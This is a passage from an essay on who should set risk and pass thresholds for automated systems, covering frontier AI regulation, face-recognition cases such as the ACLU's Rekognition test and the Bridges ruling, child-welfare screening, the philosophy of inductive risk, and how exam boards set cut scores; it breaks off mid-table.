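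Revenue cut-offs may protect startups less than they seem to. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that startups dispute whether the $500 million exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. The exemptions that weaken the charge of regulatory capture also leave more of the smaller models outside the rules. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about such models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

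Sacks has shown a motive, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard he would still have to show that the plan departs from the public's interest. An incumbent can profit from a rule that burdens its rivals, as Stigler would have expected, and Anthropic had joined the stock market less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. A speed limit for everyone might also suit a leading company that fears being overtaken. But the blocking power would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and Congress has not passed the plan. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), the journalist Timothy Noah takes a position between Sacks and Amodei, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. He seems right that they should not draft the rules, whatever their motives, because a company can propose a sensible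 blocking power and still write the exceptions to suit itself.

Sacks would rather rely on the courts. In September he said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", CBS News reported. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) described Sacks's preference for product liability over official approval. Under liability, no official has to choose a threshold in advance, and a company that causes harm pays for it. The threat of a lawsuit can also push companies to address risks that regulators have overlooked.

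Liability works better for a faulty product than for a catastrophe. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so companies would have the least financial reason to prevent the largest harms, and a court would rule only after people had died. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation, and says a company that complies with the regulations should still be liable if it was careless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

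### Knowledge, speed and reversal

Critics of public authority often object that officials know too little about frontier AI. Developers do know far more about their own models, which is a reason to make them share their evidence. The EU can already require this, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would help. Officials could also set a limit on risk and leave companies to show how they stay below it, so officials would not have to invent every test. Koessler and her co-authors warn that a regulator would still need expertise, because it would have to check each company's risk estimate and might have to produce its own. A government that takes the power to block a model therefore has to pay for people who can evaluate one.

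The objection that public authorities are too slow is harder to answer. In a June essay with the same title as Anthropic's proposal, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington", and eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. The usual remedy is for a legislature to give an agency broad power and let it update the details. The FDA already had such power over oximeters, but still took more than four years after the Michigan study to produce a draft. A power to stop a particular model would help more than a power to write guidance, because officials could use it before they had agreed on a general threshold.

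The next government can also undo a threshold. Koessler et al. (2024) describe a US executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Federal agencies have also retreated from the four-fifths rule, a threshold that had lasted for decades. Company policies are no more permanent, and they never bind competitors.

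Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to be stricter in most areas, because a statute is harder to repeal than an executive order and several governments are harder to capture or replace than one. Anthropic's June proposal would let Congress override state safety laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as the company's own framework. Without that condition, Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker federal one, and a developer could then loosen a threshold that it now has to publish and follow.

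## The view that affected people should have a say or a veto

The FDA is as accountable to patients with dark skin as to anyone else, but its oximeter test did little to protect them. An authority can overlook harm that it doesn't suffer, which is the main reason for giving the people who do suffer it some influence over the threshold.

Affected people know things about errors that nobody else records. When the police stop the wrong man, the force may log a false positive, but not the shift he missed at work or the neighbours who were watching. The other parties also have more reason to count some errors than others. A force may hear about a suspect its software missed if that suspect commits another crime, but an innocent person whom officers question and release has little reason to report the mistake.

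However, people can know how an error harms them without knowing how common it is. When hiring software turns down a job applicant, the applicant sees only a rejection. Affected people therefore usually need an organisation to collect evidence for them. They can then try to influence a threshold by testing the system themselves, suing or taking part in a consultation, but only a vote or veto gives them control over it.

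### The ACLU's test of Amazon's software

In 2018 anyone could use Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and Amazon was marketing it to the police. But Amazon had declined to submit it to NIST for testing, according to *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a 2019 Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Amazon said the test would not work on its cloud-based search, although a NIST official pointed out that companies with similar services had taken part.

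The ACLU of Northern California ran its own test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, which cost $12.33. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU searched 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default match threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested.

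Each search compared one politician with 25,000 photographs, so the test involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched only one photograph, the software made one false match in about 480,000 comparisons. Amazon could accurately have quoted that figure, and a member of Congress could accurately have quoted 1 in 19, the share of members falsely matched. The second figure is more useful to somebody whose photograph the police run through the system.

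Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. About one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. The racial mix of the arrest photographs may explain part of the gap, as the make-up of NIST's database did for women born in East Asia. The ACLU also did not search for anyone known to be in the database, so its test could not show how many true matches the police would lose at a stricter setting. Members of Congress are not a typical sample of the people police look for, but the ACLU wanted Congress to impose a moratorium, and the test had falsely matched 28 of its members.

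### Amazon's reply and what the police used

Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. Matt Wood, Amazon's general manager for artificial intelligence, wrote that 80% suited many general uses but not public safety, for which the company recommended 99%. BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018) reported Wood's claim that the misidentification rate fell to zero at 99%. This was a fair technical point, but it left out the true matches that the police would miss at the higher threshold.

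Amazon had not recommended a consistent threshold, though. The ACLU (2018) cited a June 2017 blog post, written by Amazon with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, that showed police how to search arrest photographs at a threshold of 85%. After the ACLU published its results, an Amazon spokesperson recommended at least 95%, and the company then settled on 99%. A police force that had followed Amazon's advice since 2017 could have used three different thresholds, and the product's default setting was a fourth.

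A spokesperson for the Washington County sheriff's office told Gizmodo that the office did not set a confidence threshold. The analyst who built the office's search page had removed the confidence scores and made the system return five faces for every search, from a database of more than 300,000 mugshots. He told the Washington Post that when a search returned nothing, deputies wondered whether they had made a mistake.

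The office had in effect set the match threshold to zero. NIST describes the same setting for crime-scene photographs, so the choice was not absurd in itself, but it left the human reviewer as the only protection against a false match. Deputies' training consisted of an emailed copy of the office's policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed the system returning a picture of a bearded white man for a mugshot of O.J. Simpson, to remind them that results needed human interpretation.

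Amazon first defended the sheriff's office. According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, a company spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon later published guidelines that again told police to use a 99% confidence level wherever a match could threaten someone's civil liberties. The ACLU's test had therefore helped change Amazon's advice, but the only police customer then publicly known kept ignoring it.

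Amazon's own decision finally stopped most police use of its facial-recognition software, Rekognition. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, the company announced a one-year moratorium, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* describes how narrow the moratorium turned out to be. In January 2024 a reporter found that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the moratorium had only ever covered face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, and that nothing showed the FBI was breaching it. That limit first appears in archived copies of Amazon's terms on 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement.

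The May 2026 terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still included the moratorium, with an exception for finding missing people. For other law enforcement agencies, the terms require trained staff, a human decision before any action that could affect someone's liberties, and a public statement about how the agency uses face recognition. They do not require a minimum match threshold, so eight years after the dispute over 80% and 99%, an agency that may use the product can still set its own.

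### Suing the police in South Wales

South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces and comparing them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, passed near the cameras twice, though he was on no watchlist. He sued the force with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019 but won on three of five grounds at the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

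One of those grounds concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued only that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. The lower court had seen "an air of unreality" in this argument because nobody had firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that the duty exists to make authorities look for information they might otherwise miss.

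The force did have some figures from a police constable who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. He found that 205 of the false alerts (98.5%) concerned people he classed as white north European, and concluded that he had seen no bias. But he knew only who had triggered an alert, not who had walked past the cameras, so he could not compare how often the system wrongly flagged people from each group.

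| Invented crowd | Others in the crowd | False alert rate, others | False alert rate, white north Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few others | 500 | 0.6% | 0.21% |
| More others | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.22% |

The same 208 false alerts could thus mean that the software was about three times as likely to flag other people wrongly, or less than a third as likely. To protect people's privacy, the force deleted the images of those who triggered no alert, so it could not recover the missing figures. The judges accepted this but said the software might still have a built-in bias that somebody needed to test for.

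The judges also rejected the argument that human checks were enough. Two people had to agree with the software's match before officers stopped anyone. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers, and that checking individual alerts did not show the force whether its software was biased.

A manager at NEC, which makes the software, testified that the training photographs included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact breakdown was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said nobody could rule out bias on that basis. The court declined to settle the technical dispute. It held that the company's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not excuse the force, because a public authority cannot delegate this duty. A force that cannot learn enough from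 its vendor therefore has to test the product, pay somebody independent to do so, or risk breaking the law by using it.

In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see Bridges's case, along with decisions in Canada and the Netherlands, as part of a trend of courts making governments test their algorithms rather than leaving that to the public. This is a large gain for affected people. The ACLU had to produce 28 false matches to get an answer from Amazon, while Bridges won without showing that the software had ever treated anyone unfairly.

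The judges criticised the force for failing to check for "an unacceptable bias" but did not say how much bias would be unacceptable, and they described the duty as one "of process and not outcome". If the force had commissioned a good test and found that its software wrongly flagged Black women twice as often as white men, it would have had to consider that result rigorously and with an open mind. The law on this duty would then have left it to decide how much weight to give the result. Such a product would fail NIST's rule for identity proofing, but the court had no comparable number to apply and did not set one.

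Bridges lost on another ground, his argument that the scanning interfered disproportionately with his private life. The court weighed the system's potentially great benefits to the whole public against its minor impact on Bridges, whose image the police had promptly deleted. A lawsuit can be a poor way to choose a threshold because the court may weigh the benefits to everyone against the harm to only one person.

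Bridges was also able to sue only because he knew about the cameras, which the police had not hidden. In Washington County, deputies did not have to mention in an arrest report that they had used face recognition. By the spring of 2019, after more than a year of searches, nobody there had challenged an arrest on the grounds of a mistaken match. There may have been no such arrests, or the people arrested may never have learned that face recognition had led the police to them.

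### Families and the Allegheny screening tool

The British judges noted that an authority that lacks information about a policy's effects will often have to consult the groups concerned. There may be a lot to consult them about, as with a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. To help the screener decide, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records on everyone involved and produces a score from 1 to 20. The county does not use the tool for reports of abuse or severe neglect, which it must investigate under state law.

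Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* gives a report a higher score when it predicts a greater chance that the authorities will eventually remove the child from home. The highest scores meet the threshold for a "mandatory screen-in", meaning an investigation. The county operates the tool and sets this threshold. If each score covered 5% of reports, a threshold of 18 would send investigators to 15% of the families and a threshold of 20 to only 5%. A higher threshold would spare some families a needless investigation but might leave some children in danger.

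Allegheny County knew that its screening tool would worry people. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) addressed whether scores were higher for Black children and whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". But answering questions about a tool already in use is a weak form of consultation, because the main decisions have been made.

Outside auditors found that many of those decisions were made in the tool's underlying design rather than in setting the trigger. The ACLU requested data and documents from the county and analysed them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) argues that technical design choices can work as policy decisions. One example is the cut-off that the tool's makers used to select which facts about a family the model would consider,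 which they called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their 2017 report. A parent might have strong views on which facts should count, but would have had to find that footnote to learn that the makers had chosen a cut-off.

The auditors also found that the tool could produce unequal rates of investigation. HRDAG (2023) reports that the ACLU and the US Justice Department were both concerned that the tool might be "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The statisticians objected that some predictors cast permanent suspicion on families and "offer no means of recourse". Changing the threshold score would change how many families the county investigates, but it would not meet that objection, because a family with a permanent mark in its records would still be closer to the threshold than an otherwise identical family without one.

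A related problem is that the tool predicts removal from home, which is a decision by the authorities. If they have been too quick to remove children from a certain kind of family, a model trained on their decisions will predict more removals from such families. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) also includes checks of the model against hospital admissions and "critical events". These checks can show whether high scores go with real danger to children, but they do not settle how much danger justifies an investigation.

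The audit revealed these choices to the public years after the county made them. Auditors can tell families what an agency decided, but families have a real say only if the agency asks them while it can still change the predictors and the trigger, and must then explain what it did with their answers.

### Votes and bans

Some elected bodies have gone further and vetoed a technology. On 26 May 2026 Erie County in New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using face recognition, after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans. Maung (2026), in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*, describes the law as one of the most restrictive in the United States. A county legislature is a public authority, like a national regulator, but shoppers in Buffalo make up a much larger share of its voters than of the national electorate, so its ban is closer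 to a veto by the people the cameras scan.

*US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports on a bill from September that would require Congress to explicitly approve federal biometric systems. An agency would have to persuade a majority to allow a system, whereas now its opponents have to persuade somebody to stop it. Legislators could also make their approval conditional on a required error rate.

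A ban is the strictest possible pass threshold, since no test result can satisfy it. Some people oppose face recognition because it makes mistakes, but others oppose it because it lets shops and governments track them. The second group might object even more to a perfectly accurate system. A vote on whether to use a technology is therefore weak evidence of which error rate the voters would accept if it were used anyway.

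The vote may also go to people who don't bear the errors. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders were due to vote on whether the company should stop selling Rekognition to government agencies unless its board found no risk to human rights. People in the Washington County mugshot database had no comparable vote on Amazon's sales.

### When affected people disagree

The Allegheny tool affects at least two groups whose interests conflict. A parent under needless investigation wants a higher threshold for investigation, while a neglected child whom nobody visits needs a lower one. The parent can organise, sue and speak at a meeting, but a small child cannot. If officials listened only to the people who came forward, they might reduce needless investigations but miss more neglected children.

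Giving each group a veto would not resolve the conflict. In the earlier invented example of a face search, only the low match threshold kept misses below 2%, and only the high one kept false positives below 1%. If crime victims could veto any setting that exceeded the first limit, and passers-by any that exceeded the second, they would block both settings. The police would go back to searching without the software, and nobody has measured the error rates of those searches. A veto favours whatever happens when people fail to agree, which may be worse for both groups than either setting.

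Disagreement among affected people is a stronger argument against giving them vetoes than against consulting them. Under any procedure, someone has to weigh errors that harm one group against errors that harm another, and a decision-maker who has heard from both groups at least knows what each could lose. But the disagreement does mean that no single organisation can speak for everyone affected. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group gave a good account of the harm to families, but a children's hospital might have asked different questions about the same data.

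Consultation can also be just for show. An agency may invite comments after it has signed the contract, or ask about privacy notices when people want to talk about the threshold. In the *Bridges* case, the court said that the equality duty was "not a question of ticking boxes", but an authority that listens carefully may still lawfully do what it had planned. That limits what people can expect from exercises such as the UK government's consultation on police face recognition. Checking whether the body publishes what it heard along with its reasons, and whether it can still change the threshold, is a better test of a consultation than counting meetings. NIST's revision of its identity rules did fairly well on both points, despite all the lobbying it attracted.

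### When everyone is affected

All four kinds of influence are harder to exercise over frontier AI. An outsider can test a model after its release, as the ACLU tested Rekognition, but by then the developer has already decided that it passed. The public version also has safeguards, so a low score may show only that the model refused to help. Volunteers who test whether a model can help with a biological weapon may also create that danger through their testing.

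Lawsuits look more promising if they follow the *Bridges* case. A claim for damages after a catastrophe comes too late, but Bridges won because the police had failed to check their software for bias, even though no one had shown that it had caused harm. But the duty he relied on binds public authorities, and most frontier models come from private companies, so a legislature would have to give citizens a similar right to make a developer show that it had looked properly for a danger.

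Individual vetoes cannot work when the affected group is nearly everyone, because somebody will always object. A majority vote of everyone affected would need a world electorate, and a national vote would return the decision to the legislatures and regulators discussed in the previous section. Company frameworks mostly do without public consultation, so this view can add a way to find out what the public would accept. A government could survey a large sample, or it could let a smaller panel of randomly chosen residents question experts for several days and then ask the panel for a risk threshold.

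The wording of the question would matter a great deal. Suppose a type of accident would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. That averages 100 deaths a year. Many people might tolerate a technology that killed 100 people every year but refuse one that might kill a million at once. They may reasonably think losing a whole city is worse than losing the same number of people over many centuries. But whoever drafts the question can raise or lower the answer by choosing which description to use.

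Respondents would also need to know what they get in return for the risk. They might accept a 1 in a million risk for a new cancer drug but not for a slightly better chatbot. A survey that mentions only the danger is likely to produce a stricter threshold than one that also describes the benefits, and a developer and a campaign group would probably write very different surveys.

Somebody then has to combine the answers, for example, when five panel members each name the highest yearly probability of a catastrophe they would accept.

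| Invented panel | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
| Member A | 0 |
| Member B | 1 in 1 billion |
| Member C | 1 in 1 million |
| Member D | 1 in 10,000 |
| Member E | 1 in 100 |

The median of the members' answers is 1 in a million, but the average is about 1 in 500 because it depends almost entirely on the most permissive member. If each member has a veto, the threshold is zero and no model passes. The organisers could change the result by a factor of about 2,000 by choosing the average over the median. If ordinary people's answers vary widely, the method of combining them needs to be public and fixed before anyone sees the results. Such variation would not show that ordinary people are unfit to answer, since regulators also disagree widely.

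A panel that agreed on 1 in a million would have set only a risk threshold. If the developer alone decided which test results met that threshold, it could accept the public's number and still control whether the model passed.

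## Whether a pass line is a measurement or a value judgement

If deciding which test results meet a public risk limit is a purely technical job, it should go to whoever understands the tests best, often the developer. If it also involves weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, knowing the science gives nobody a special right to do it. The five views on who should set the threshold disagree on this point. Philosophers of science debated a general version of the question in the 1950s, and most of what they said applies to AI tests.

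### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements even when they do their work well, because part of that work is accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that level of confidence was enough.

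Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. A natural reply is that scientists can report how probable the hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this reply with a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same evidence could justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would therefore serve either the doctor or the vet badly, while one who reported a probability would let each of them decide. NIST similarly directs police forces and airports to different figures for the same face recognition software.

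Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have judged the evidence for it to be strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

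However, the two men hardly disagree about pass/fail verdicts. A pass is a decision to do something, such as release a model, and Jeffrey wanted scientists to stay out of such decisions because they depend on values. His reply is a good defence of a tester who publishes error rates, but not of a tester or developer who issues a pass and calls it a finding.

### How the costs fix the threshold

Jeffrey's rule for rational choice is to compare what each option can be expected to gain or lose. Applied to a model, it gives a formula for the threshold. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C_FP the cost of wrongly holding back a safe model (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one (a false negative). Holding the model back is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Releasing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous,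 so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the harm from a wrong release to the harm from a wrong delay matters. In the table, two people agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but one thinks a wrong release is 99 times as bad as a wrong delay and the other thinks it is 9 times as bad.

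| | Costs of 1 and 99 | Costs of 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for holding back | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of holding back | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of releasing | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Better choice | Hold back | Release |

If one evaluator accepts a probability of harm up to 1% and another accepts up to 10%, they will reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence when the estimate falls between those limits, and neither has made an error. More testing would end the dispute only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

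The formula also quantifies Koessler and her co-authors' point about harm to outsiders. Suppose a wrong release would harm society 99 times as much as a wrong delay, but would harm the developer only 4 times as much as a wrong delay, because the developer would bear so little of the harm from release. Society's threshold is then 1%, while the developer's is 20%. An honest, competent developer that considered only its own losses would release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

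Real decisions usually offer more than two options. Jeffrey observed that a skater unsure of the ice cannot choose to fall only partway in. A developer can come close to such a middle option by releasing a model with safeguards. If the safeguards reduced the model's usefulness, for a loss of 0.2, and prevented nine-tenths of the harm, the expected loss at p = 5% would be about 0.7 for the person who assigns a loss of 99 to a wrong release. That is lower than the expected loss from either withholding the model or releasing it without safeguards. Someone still has to decide how much the lost usefulness and the remaining harm matter.

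Often nobody can give a defensible value for p. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With losses of 1 and 99, the rule would require holding a model back however unlikely the danger was. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible on some occasions, and said nobody had worked out which. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions is similarly cautious. Deciding whether to be that cautious when the probabilities are unknown also requires a value judgement.

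### Judgements made before the result

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if scientists can produce the probability without making value judgements of their own. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they often can't. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times. At the middle dose, they found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in the original reading, 27 in a 1980 reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and 9 in a 1990 reading for the paper industry.

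Pathologists had adopted a new classification system before the last reading, which may explain some of the fall. But the seven experts who used it still disagreed, and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Treating every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, so regulators may protect the public too little, while treating every one as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Pathologists can usually avoid thinking about these consequences if they don't know which dose each animal received, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, which could give the dose away.

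Whether an AI model passes can depend on how graders treat borderline answers. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and six answers are clearly dangerous while twelve are borderline. The failure rate is 2% if the graders ignore the borderline answers and 6% if they count them, so with a limit of 5%, the model would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

A follower of Jeffrey could ask the testers to publish both rates, and the testers should do so. But a test involves many such choices, and ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result. In practice testers choose one or a few, and Douglas points out that the public cannot allow for risks of error that it never hears about. In her account, values help decide which mistakes to guard against when the evidence is unclear, and they matter very little when there is almost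 no chance of a mistake. Scientists still may not see whatever they would like to see, because wanting a growth to be harmless is no evidence that it is.

Philosophers still disagree about how far the argument applies. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original version but argues that scientists who advise policymakers must make value judgements for practical reasons. Brian MacGillivray has defended the ideal of value-free risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The weaker claim, that testers make value judgements in practice, is enough for AI tests, because the results they publish already contain such judgements,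 even if a perfect tester could leave them all to others.

### What clean trials prove

A threshold is still not just a matter of taste, because measurement limits what a tester can claim. If a system fails in 1% of trials, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Those trials can't support a stronger claim at the same confidence level, whether an expert or a legislator sets the threshold.

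The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion as the limit gets stricter.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

The last row corresponds to the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years to demonstrate it, so engineers reason from the design instead. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and a manufacturer can test each part separately. Frontier developers can't yet do this with much confidence, because they have a poor understanding of how their models work internally and a trick that defeats one safeguard may also defeat the next.

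The confidence level is also a choice. The same 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 0.8% at 90% confidence and below 1.5% at 99%. Rudner quoted a statistician as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the levels in common use, and argued that a scientist who picks one decides how much risk of error to take.

Small tests can also miss real dangers. If a dose of dioxin gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 50 rats in a group would develop an extra tumour. Douglas notes that a study this small cannot detect such an effect, though it would matter enormously in a population of millions. Larger studies are expensive. Even a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. So scientists who saw no effect at the lowest dose could conclude either that the dose was safe or that the study was too small to detect the harm. Countries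 that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred attempts by one team with one favourite technique are much weaker evidence than 300 attempts by strangers. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that confidence in such evidence depends on how well the tests represent and cover real conditions, and that no set of past results can guarantee future behaviour. In one of its examples, a developer infers that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions, which people have used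 safely for over a year. But if the new model is more capable, people may use it for things they never tried with the old ones.

A failure rate is also different from p, the probability that a model is dangerous. To estimate p from test results, an expert needs an opinion about how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, and it does not flag a new model. An expert who began with even odds should now put the chance that the model is dangerous at 17%, while one who began at 5% should put it at about 1%. With a threshold of 10%, the first would hold the model back and the second would release it. They disagree about a fact that the test has not settled, and because it is a fact, experts are the right people to argue about it.

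### How exam boards set pass marks

Exam boards routinely set pass thresholds, but Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, that there is no "true" cut score for even a perfect panel to find. They describe eight methods for setting one. One of the most popular is the Angoff method, which William Angoff suggested in 1971 and credited to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. MacDougall (2015), in *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine*, found that UK medical schools used it as their only method for 15 of 26 multiple-choice final exams.

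The organisers choose judges who know the subject and the students. The judges agree on what a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, is like. Each judge then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer each exam question correctly. Judges who find this hard can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get it right. If the estimates differ widely, a judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and any judge may revise. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects a borderline candidate to get.

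| Invented example | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Question 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Question 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Question 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The three scores average 3.5, which would put the pass mark at 70%. Their median is 3.2, which would put it at 64%. On an exam with 100 questions like these, a student with 67 marks would fail under the average and pass under the median. Zieky and Perie describe both rules, along with a compromise that drops the highest and lowest scores, and leave the choice to the organisers.

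Whichever rule the organisers use, the panel's number is provisional, and policymakers adopt it or move it depending on which mistake they think is worse. For a test that licenses airline pilots, passing somebody who deserves to fail is the worse mistake, so the pass mark should go up. For a school exam, some people think that failing weak students punishes them for the school's faults, while others think that passing them harms everyone. Zieky and Perie call the choice between these mistakes "a matter of values, not of empirical truth". They also note that a university might need a higher standard of English from foreign students in its English department than from those in mathematics, which is Jeffrey's point about the child and the monkey.

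### How far panels differ

Medical schools offer a good check on the method because their panels have judged identical questions. *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools* (Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues) compared 19 schools in 2013/14 and 26 the following year. The gap between the strictest and most lenient pass marks was 14.5 percentage points in the first year and 25 in the second, though the middle half of schools were within about 6 points of each other in each year. Schools that were strict in one year tended to be strict in the next, so the differences were not just noise. Neither the choice of method nor the time allowed per question explained them.

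Taylor and co-authors illustrated the possible effect of such gaps by assuming that 3% of students scored in each five-point band between the lowest and highest pass marks. In a school with 200 students, 18 students in the first year and 30 in the second would have passed under the most lenient standard but failed under the strictest. The real effect was probably smaller, since the shared questions made up only about a third of each exam and students who failed could usually try again.

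*Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) found a narrower range when nine schools judged the same 49 questions. Four set the pass mark at 50%, one at 55% and four at 60%. But the panels were poor at predicting which questions students would find hard. They expected too much of borderline students on difficult questions and too little on easy ones, and one school's panel gave 39 of the 49 questions a figure of 50%. Judges who knew the curriculum well set lower standards than those who did not, although the second group had only eight judges.

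A single national pass mark would treat students alike, but somebody would have to choose it. Hope, Kluth and colleagues (2021) modelled this in *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, using results from schools that had used the same questions. A pass mark that failed 5% of students at the highest-scoring schools would have failed up to 40% at low-scoring ones. One that failed 5% at the low-scoring schools would have failed almost nobody at the others. The figures cannot show whether the first mark would protect patients or keep good doctors out of work.

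Expert panels therefore narrow the range of reasonable thresholds without reducing it to a single number. A panel for frontier AI would probably do worse, because medical teachers have seen many borderline students, but no biologist has seen a model that is only just able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Zieky and Perie advise checking a panel's estimates against the results of real candidates, but for the most dangerous abilities there may be no such results until a model has already caused harm.

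### What experts can settle

Each part of an acceptance criterion contains a question for experts and another that expertise can't answer.

| Part of the criterion | Experts can work out | Somebody with authority must decide |
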